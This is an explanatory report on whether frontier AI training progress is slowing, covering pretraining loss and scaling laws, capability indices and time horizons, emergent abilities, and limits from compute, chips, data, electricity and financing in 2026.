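# Is progress in training frontier AI models slowing, and can the next leap be foreseen?

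## What is measured when people ask whether training progress is slowing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train new ones at great expense, and observers have long disagreed about whether each round of training still brings as much improvement as the one before. In 2024 the news was full of rumours of a slowdown, but by November 2026 people were talking about an acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI-testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that one measure of OpenAI's training progress had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This reversal comes partly from a real change in the models and partly from people using "progress" to mean several different quantities, which sometimes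 diverge.

### How a frontier model is made

Training starts with a neural network whose weights, its billions of adjustable numbers, are random. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the network a very large body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program compares those probabilities with the token that follows, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, the habits of programming languages and much else that helps predict the next token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that this simple process produces.

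Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Later training changes that, and much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt (by running the code, say, or comparing the answer with a known one), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Microsoft AI (2026), reporting on its model MAI-Thinking-1, plotted scores on mathematics and coding tests during RL and described a method built for "log-linear" climbs over many thousands of steps. Log-linear means roughly equal gains for each doubling of the training, so each further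 point takes more training than the last. Engineers aim for curves of that shape, so a bend in one is not by itself evidence that something has gone wrong.

A finished model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses to answer a question, which researchers call test-time compute. Every token the model writes requires computation, so the simplest way to use more is to write more. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem in writing, often at length, before they answer.

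In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate how much of the recent improvement comes from models working for longer and how much comes from RL making them better at any given length. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was developed from the older one. Ord plotted the newer model's score against the number of tokens it wrote and read off the score at the older model's length. On hard competition mathematics, the newer model was 6 percentage points ahead at equal length, and writing up to 30 times as much added another 28. On a graduate-level science test, it was 9 points ahead at equal length, and writing more added another 15.

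That comparison covers one pair of models from early in the history of reasoning training, and it relies on a guess about how they are related. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* also objects to the way of counting. Larger tasks take more work whether a model or a person does them, so the model's cost should be measured as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If a new model does better at the same fraction, the gain does not come from test-time compute. This objection is strongest where models have moved on to longer tasks, and weaker against Ord's fixed sets of problems. The source of the gain matters financially because a company pays for training once but for test-time compute at every use.

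### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss is the average error of a pretrained model in predicting text it has not seen. For a text of T tokens, the formula is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(next token | all the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

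*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model sees "I" and has to predict the other three words, one at a time. If it gives "really" a probability of 1/2, "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8 (the numbers are invented), the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average, 1.386, is the loss.

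Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 1/4, the loss would have been 1.155 and the perplexity about 3.2. Labs often quote "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) does the same calculation in base 2. The three words then take 1, 2 and 3 bits, the least space in which someone with the model could store them. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, and Pachocki uses the two terms interchangeably.

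Loss depends on the test text and on how a lab splits text into tokens, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's published figures come from a sample of its own code, so a lower figure from another company would not show that its model is better. Loss also leaves out everything after pretraining. Kaplan stresses that it does not depend on the RL stage, and OpenAI reports that written reasoning does not reduce it either, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).

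### Compute, efficiency, capability scores and time horizons

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures effort, and outsiders mostly have to estimate it because labs keep it secret, so published figures can be far off. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had generally assumed. Figures also differ in what they include. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that McCandlish's figure covers RL as well as pretraining, whereas older comparisons often cover only pretraining.

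Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. In a small-scale example quoted by Willison (2026), the researcher Andrej Karpathy said that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019 and that he could beat its score for about $73, which means the cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. Cheaper chips account for some of that, so the algorithmic part is smaller. The rate also depends on the size of the training run, because many innovations help little in small runs and a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's made-up example, one design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵.

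The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a measure of results. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring, into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

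score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known results, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same tests, provided that enough other models link those tests together.

The S-curve also shows why a single benchmark is a poor way to detect a slowdown. Equal steps in capability can take a score from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, so the gains shrink even when capability grows at a constant rate.

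Epoch scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8 and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at 152. The uncertainty is considerable, particularly for older models. GPT-4's interval runs from about 115 to 133. A single score also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

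METR's time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the tasks take a person, and the model may need far less time. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so people usually quote a doubling time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a doubling every 7 months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year, and a doubling every 3.5 months multiplies it by about 10.

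Ho and colleagues also connected the two capability measures. A model's time horizon is about exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is its capability score before rescaling to the public index. Each gain of 0.19 in C, or roughly 4.5 points on the public index, therefore doubles the horizon. A straight line on the ECI chart corresponds to exponential growth in hours, so the same models can appear to show steady or runaway progress depending on which measure is plotted.

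### Four claims in one word

Discussing whether pretraining had stalled, Ord distinguished three things that people confuse with one another. The list below adds a fourth, which is what most people outside the field have in mind.

1. The scaling law fails. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates pretraining loss to compute, model size and data, and it would fail if bigger training runs stopped lowering the loss by the amount it predicts.
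2. Compute grows more slowly. The formula holds, but labs take longer to reach each tenfold increase.
3. Each tenfold increase in compute buys less of practical use. Loss falls on schedule, and the better predictor is not much better at the work people want done.
4. Overall capability rises more slowly, counting every source of improvement together.

Almost three years after GPT-4, Ord thought the scaling law might well still hold, but complained that yearly growth in pretraining compute had dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase had become less valuable. Evidence that the law still holds does not rebut that complaint. A chart of loss against release dates does not test the law either, because loss could fall over time through more compute, better algorithms or better data. Raschka reads OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining has not plateaued,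 but would still like to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis.

OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 show that overall capability can rise while pretraining loss stays flat. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures assembled by Kaplan in which GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. Somebody who tracked only the loss of these models would have missed this 22-point rise between May 2024 and April 2025. The scaling law predicts equal loss if the three models had much the same pretraining, so the flat loss does not count against it.

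GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, is the opposite case. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to pretrain it as GPT-4, by the estimate Ord used, and its loss fell to about 0.876. It scored 137, ten points above GPT-4o but twelve below o3, which had a higher loss. Ord took OpenAI's disappointment with GPT-4.5, and its quick withdrawal, as a sign that extra pretraining now brought too little improvement for the compute it required. The comparison with o3 is a little unfair, though, because GPT-4.5 never went through reasoning training, so its score doesn't show how well its stronger base model would have performed after RL. Kaplan thinks a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capability, but not a maximum.

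Even the claim about overall capability depends on the metric. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four metrics and found no acceleration on one of them, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools. Recent RL has not focused on those conditions, which may be why progress on the benchmark did not accelerate.

### Size, timing and kind

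A leap is a gain within a few months that is well above what the recent trend implied. It can be unpredictable in its size, its timing, or what the new model will be able to do, and being good at predicting one of these doesn't help much with the others.

The size of the next leap is the easiest part to foresee, at least for loss and inside a lab. Kaplan says researchers there can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The forecast applies only if the training run takes place. It doesn't cover when the chips will arrive or when the company will start the run, and outsiders seldom know either date.

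In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist reads the ECI data as showing that OpenAI's best scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The data are sparse and this reading is open to dispute. If it is right, a forecaster who knew in advance that reasoning training would double a lab's pace would have predicted the size of the change correctly for both companies, but could still have been off by about a year on when it would happen at Anthropic.

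Pachocki's forecasts are only partly specified. One is that further transformative capabilities should arrive as OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but it gives no date and does not list the capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another, that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, but this forecast does not specify how large they would be.

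The kind of ability a new model will have looks hardest of all to predict. When OpenAI released its loss chart, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post that thezvi quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. That claim is hard to check, but to turn a predicted loss into a predicted ability, a forecaster would need that mapping before the model existed.

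## Why training loss is predictable and new abilities are less so

Predicting a future model's loss is much easier than predicting its abilities, because loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. The usual formula for the curve is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

where L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. E is a floor, the irreducible loss. It exists because the start of a sentence rarely settles how the sentence will go on, so even a perfect predictor would make errors. The remainder, A × C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets how large it is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

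### Where the formula comes from

The first widely used version came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. Loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, and the trend held while compute grew about a hundred-million-fold. Their formula let loss approach zero, although they noted that the curve would have to flatten first.

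An exponent of 0.05 means steeply diminishing returns. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The 2020 formula has no floor, so these figures apply to the whole loss.

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that labs had been training models that were too large on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a lab with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla took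 the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many weights but far less training text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. A scaling law therefore describes one way of training, and a better method can reach a lower loss with the same compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues also split the reducible loss into two parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fit was wrong, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They put the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69, with exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a lab that divides it in the best way gets back the simpler formula, with a = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.18.

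That exponent is much larger than 0.05. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reanalysed the same data and got 0.16 or 0.178, depending on the method. At those values, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly 50 to 75 times the compute, compared with about a million times at an exponent of 0.05.

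The two formulas can still give similar forecasts, because the newer one applies the faster decline to only part of the loss. For a model with a starting loss of 2.50, the table compares the 2020 formula with one that has a floor of 1.80, which leaves only 0.70 that can be reduced.

| Compute | No floor, a = 0.05 | Floor of 1.80, a = 0.178 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10× | 2.23 | 2.26 |
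| 100× | 1.99 | 2.11 |
| 1,000× | 1.77 | 2.00 |

A researcher could barely tell the two formulas apart after one tenfold increase, but after three, the formula without a floor gives a loss below the other formula's floor.

Under both formulas, each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Under the formula with a floor, each reduction is about two-thirds of the previous one. Diminishing returns in loss are therefore part of the law and give no reason to think it has failed. A lab would have reason to think so if its loss came out clearly above the curve it had fitted to earlier runs of the same kind.

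A bend in a loss chart isn't enough evidence either. Researchers often plot loss on logarithmic axes, where a law without a floor is a straight line but, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out, a law with a floor should curve. They also note that leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its real size.

### How far ahead the law can be trusted

Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to models with up to 2.6 billion weights. The exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on how high they allowed the floor to be. A formula with two shrinking terms, one fast and one slow, fitted better and lowered the estimated floor from about 1.05 to 0.11. If the lower floor is right, labs have far more loss left to remove. Removing it would take a lot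 of compute, because the slow term has an exponent of only about 0.03, so ten times the compute cuts it by about 7%.

Forecasting from very small models is also difficult because they are very sensitive to training settings, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. When they repeated the fit on different samples of small runs, the estimates of the floor varied widely. The forecasts agreed near the model sizes they had measured but diverged at larger sizes.

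A careful lab can still predict a large model's loss from much smaller training runs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. That forecast was for one planned model, trained by a method the company had already chosen.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents are fixed and that changes in data or architecture affect only constants such as A. It puts the compute exponent at one-sixth, or about 0.167, which is within the range that Barkeshli and colleagues found. If the idea is right, a better design saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and no design avoids diminishing returns. That would be hard to reconcile with the efficiency gains Davidson describes, which grow with scale.

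The idea is still a hypothesis, and some of Barkeshli and colleagues' other results count against it. The exponent for model size was about 0.98 on a very simple artificial language and about 0.5 on real text, so the data seems to matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) more cautiously treats a scaling law as a local description of measurements, whose slope can change under different conditions. On this view, a scaling law is a good guide to the next training run but not to the distant future.

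### How an ability can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and a particular ability may matter for very few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, such as carrying digits in long addition, and that a model gives the right token a probability of 0.001 without the skill and 0.9 with it. Learning the skill lowers the loss on those tokens by ln(900), or about 6.8, but lowers the average loss by only about 0.0007. A model can therefore become reliable at the skill without a visible change in its loss curve.

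The smooth curve may be the sum of many such jumps. Barkeshli and colleagues describe an earlier theory in which text draws on a long list of separate skills, a few common and most rare. If how often the skills are needed follows a power law, as the reducible loss does, the small drops in loss from learning each skill add up to a power law as well. This can't be the whole explanation, because Barkeshli and colleagues also found scaling laws when they trained models on random walks around a network of points, data with no power-law pattern in it.

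Long tasks can produce a jump for another reason. Suppose a task has 100 steps, every step must succeed, and an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at the next. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes the task with probability p^100:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

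From the top of the table to the bottom, the model improves by less than five percentage points when tested on single steps, but goes from useless to fairly dependable when tested on whole tasks.

By the same arithmetic, a model that is 99% reliable at each step can complete tasks of up to about 69 steps at least half the time. At 99.9% reliability the limit is about 693 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the tasks about ten times as long. This is one way steady improvement could produce rapid growth in time horizons.

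Real tasks often break these assumptions. A model that checks its work can fix a bad step, so one error doesn't always ruin the task. One very hard step can also decide the result. If a model succeeds at that step only 20% of the time, its success rate on the whole task can't exceed 20%, even if it does the other 99 steps perfectly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called abilities that small models lack and large models have "emergent abilities". By their definition, quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), nobody can predict such an ability simply by extending the trend in small models' scores. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples. Models score at the level of random guessing up to a certain size, then well above it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With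 Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts that many people took this as evidence that abilities can't be forecast at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. Suppose a model is tested on sums with five-digit answers and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing metrics with smoother ones, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct token, the sharp jumps they examined became gradual curves.

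All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. Someone who needs a five-digit sum can't use an answer with only four correct digits. Whether a jump is "real" depends partly on whether one cares about the model's internal progress or about what people can do with it, and for most practical purposes the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one.

A sudden change in ability can still be predictable. If a model's reliability on each step of a task improves smoothly, a forecaster can extend that trend and calculate when the model will start to complete whole tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a similar method called PassUntil, which measures success rates finely enough to detect progress that an ordinary test would record as zero. Forecasters can then use results from small models to predict the chance of solving a given problem.

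However, the forecast has to be very accurate. If a model is 99.9% reliable per step, it will complete 90% of 100-step tasks, but a forecaster who expected 99.5% would predict only 61%.

Changing the metric also doesn't remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues on improvements that remain "stubbornly emergent". On some benchmarks, only models trained with a lot of compute beat random guessing, according to *Signal and Noise* (2025). Small models' scores on those benchmarks give researchers almost nothing to extrapolate from, unless someone finds a finer measure on which small models improve.

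### How well loss predicts performance on particular tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. They found that performance followed a simple function of loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse as loss improved, rose and fell, jumped, varied too noisily to fit, or showed no trend.

Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, produced an up-and-down curve in one research project and a clean one in another. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because the models' losses were too close together. Better experiments might therefore raise the 39% figure, but it is still a strong reason not to assume that any given task will follow the loss.

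Predictions look better when their errors are averaged over many tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a standard S-shaped formula predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56%. A neural network that learned from other models' training histories reduced the error to 1.99%. The network also uses the model's accuracy from earlier in training, so it extends a trend that is already under way. An average error of 2% can also hide large errors on the few tasks where a new ability appears, which matter most for foreseeing a leap.

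Scores on broad tests are easier to forecast. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) summarises earlier work in which scores on MMLU and BBH, two large collections of varied questions, followed a predictable S-curve. Averaging over many questions probably smooths out jumps in individual skills, much as it does for loss. But the paper adds that models trained with equal compute on different data can get different scores.

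Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss have equal abilities, provided that they learned from the same data. This held across different sizes, architectures and training settings, and even for abilities that nobody could have predicted in advance. Lourie and colleagues, who rely on this finding in their 2026 work, checked it on several simple tests and got the same result.

This is consistent with the 39% figure, because loss can determine what a model is able to do even when nobody can predict those abilities from it. Once a lab has tested a model at a loss of 2.0, it knows roughly what a cheaper model trained on the same data to the same loss will be able to do. But a new frontier model usually reaches a lower loss than any earlier model, so the lab has no such example to go by.

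### Where the argument from loss breaks down

Training loss is largely predictable for a lab that keeps its method and data fixed and does not extrapolate too far. This does not make progress in particular abilities predictable, because the loss curve shows how large the average error will be but not which errors will disappear.

Predicting abilities from training loss does work for some tasks. It is most likely to work for broad tests of knowledge and skill, and for narrower tasks on which small models already succeed some of the time and improve steadily. It is least reliable for tasks that no existing model can begin to do, and for long tasks where one mistake ruins the result. Unfortunately, much of the work people want to hand over to AI is of this less predictable kind.

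Frontier labs also change their training in ways that make loss a less reliable guide to ability. They revise their training data between models, so two models with the same loss can differ in ability, and they add a long RL stage whose effects do not show up in pretraining loss, as with GPT-4o and o3.

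## Compute, data, money and efficiency: can the inputs keep growing?

Because of diminishing returns, a lab has to keep multiplying its compute to keep its loss falling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Continued growth depends on the supply of chips, electricity, text and money. If these run short, further progress would depend largely on whether better algorithms could make up the shortfall.

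### The record so far

A training run gets bigger when a lab uses more chips, better chips or more months. These are Epoch AI's latest growth rates:

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier language-model runs | 5× | since 2020 |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5× | recent trend |
| Length of frontier runs | 1.4× | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
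| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Largest single data center | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 |

The first row is the most widely known, but it is also the least certain for recent models. Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold a year, and lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is a "speculative" 1.5 × 10²⁶, with a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. If growth had slowed from fivefold to threefold a year, the largest run after two years would be 2.8 times smaller than the old trend implied. The range for Claude Opus 4 alone spans a factor of four, so a real slowdown could go unnoticed for some time.

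Outsiders know more about the labs' total computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) draws on OpenAI's disclosures that its data centers used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because chips also improved, OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power use, about 17-fold in those two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, the industry's usual unit of computing power. But OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models.

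### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Epoch AI estimated that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year and that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. The reason is that a lab that waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose a lab has to finish by a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. Starting T years before the deadline gives T years of training with methods that are T years old, so the run is worth

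T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumed that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the longest sensible run is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. On the trend, labs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Epoch AI still publishes those figures, but newer inputs give a shorter limit. With Epoch's current rate for chips, 1.49-fold a year, the limit is 8.0 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Davidson has heard rumoured, it is about 4.4 months. The argument still holds, but nine months is probably too high, and runs should stop lengthening sooner if algorithms improve faster.

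Labs also have commercial reasons to end training runs earlier. In a podcast recorded in 2025, Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data, said runs of three to six months seemed reasonable, because a lab can't start turning a model into a product until pretraining ends. Without longer runs, Edelman expected growth to slow from fivefold a year to 2.5- to 3-fold, and suspected that the slowdown had already begun.

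A lab could make up for this for a while by putting more of its chips into one run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40%. At that rate, all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have performed about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, ten times the estimate for Grok 4's training. No lab would use all its chips this way, because it also needs them to serve customers and run experiments, but the size of its largest run depends partly on how it chooses to divide them.

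### Chips, power and building time

The supply of new chips is growing more slowly than the labs' use of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two labs started with a combined 20% and grew fourfold a year while the world total grew threefold, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

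After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the world's AI spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to dramatically speed up economic growth. But it does not expect growth to stop suddenly, because even constant spending adds chips every year.

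Sales of new computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown may only be a lull before the sales figures include Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Other suppliers are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

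Electricity and construction looked like tighter limits in 2025 than they do now. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that each tenfold increase in scale needs a bigger site that takes longer to build, citing Meta's Hyperion data center, then expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest site. Companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in about two years, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

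Local opposition could lengthen those times again. American voters backed limits on data centers in the November 2026 midterm elections (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Such limits would take a while to affect training, since companies are already building many of the sites they need for 2028. This lead time also makes computing power one of the easier inputs to forecast.

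### Text, repeated text and reinforcement learning

The stock of text grows much more slowly than compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a lab with ten times the compute should train on about 3.2 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, and expected models to be using all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032.

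*Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a forum post, projects that the largest model of 2028 will be trained with 2 × 10²⁸ operations, compared with 1.3 × 10²⁷ in 2026. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, the 2028 run would need about 260 trillion tokens, nearly the whole stock. Using its own assumptions about model design, the post projects that the 2028 model will need 4.5 times as much data as it will have, and casts doubt on how much of the extra compute will be useful.

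Labs can delay this by reusing text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as using new text. Four times the text supports 16 times the compute, a level that compute growing fivefold a year would reach in less than two years. Labs can also choose better text or have models write more. Synthetic text works best where a program can check it, as in mathematics and code. It is less clear how far synthetic text can replace human writing on other subjects.

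RL depends more on tasks and ways to check answers than on new text, so a shortage of text doesn't limit it directly. Because RL began as a small part of training, labs could increase it very quickly without using much more compute overall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff said in early 2025 that this pace could last only one or two more years. If they were right, the rapid growth should end by early 2027, and RL would then grow no faster than the labs' total compute.

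### Who pays, and what the share falls could do

The largest cloud and internet companies pay for most of the construction, and they are running short of spare cash. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put their capital spending at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on course for $770 billion in the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that by late October, five of them planned to spend up to $828 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that this spending would exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter.

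They therefore rely increasingly on investors. Veiga (2026) reported in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* that Alphabet was raising $80 billion by selling shares and that Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds.

The best evidence that investors will keep paying is Anthropic's borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the money bought Google's TPU chips, and Broadcom promised to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt with that protection but required 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

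That conclusion came before the autumn. Broadcom and Google, which gave a similar guarantee for data centers, profit from the same boom as Anthropic, so a bad enough slump could hurt the guarantors and the borrower together.

AI shares then fell in several steps. In late October, worries about spending helped wipe $1 trillion from the companies in the Nasdaq 100. On November 5, after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, reported that investors feared a premature end to the data center boom. Two weeks later the Nasdaq lost 10% in its worst week since 2020, according to Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. Croucher blames the cost of money more than doubts about AI, as interest rates were rising and the European Central Bank had found that most of the big American cloud companies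 were spending more cash than they earned. A leadership crisis at Nvidia added to the fall. Anthropic still completed the largest stock-market flotation in history that week.

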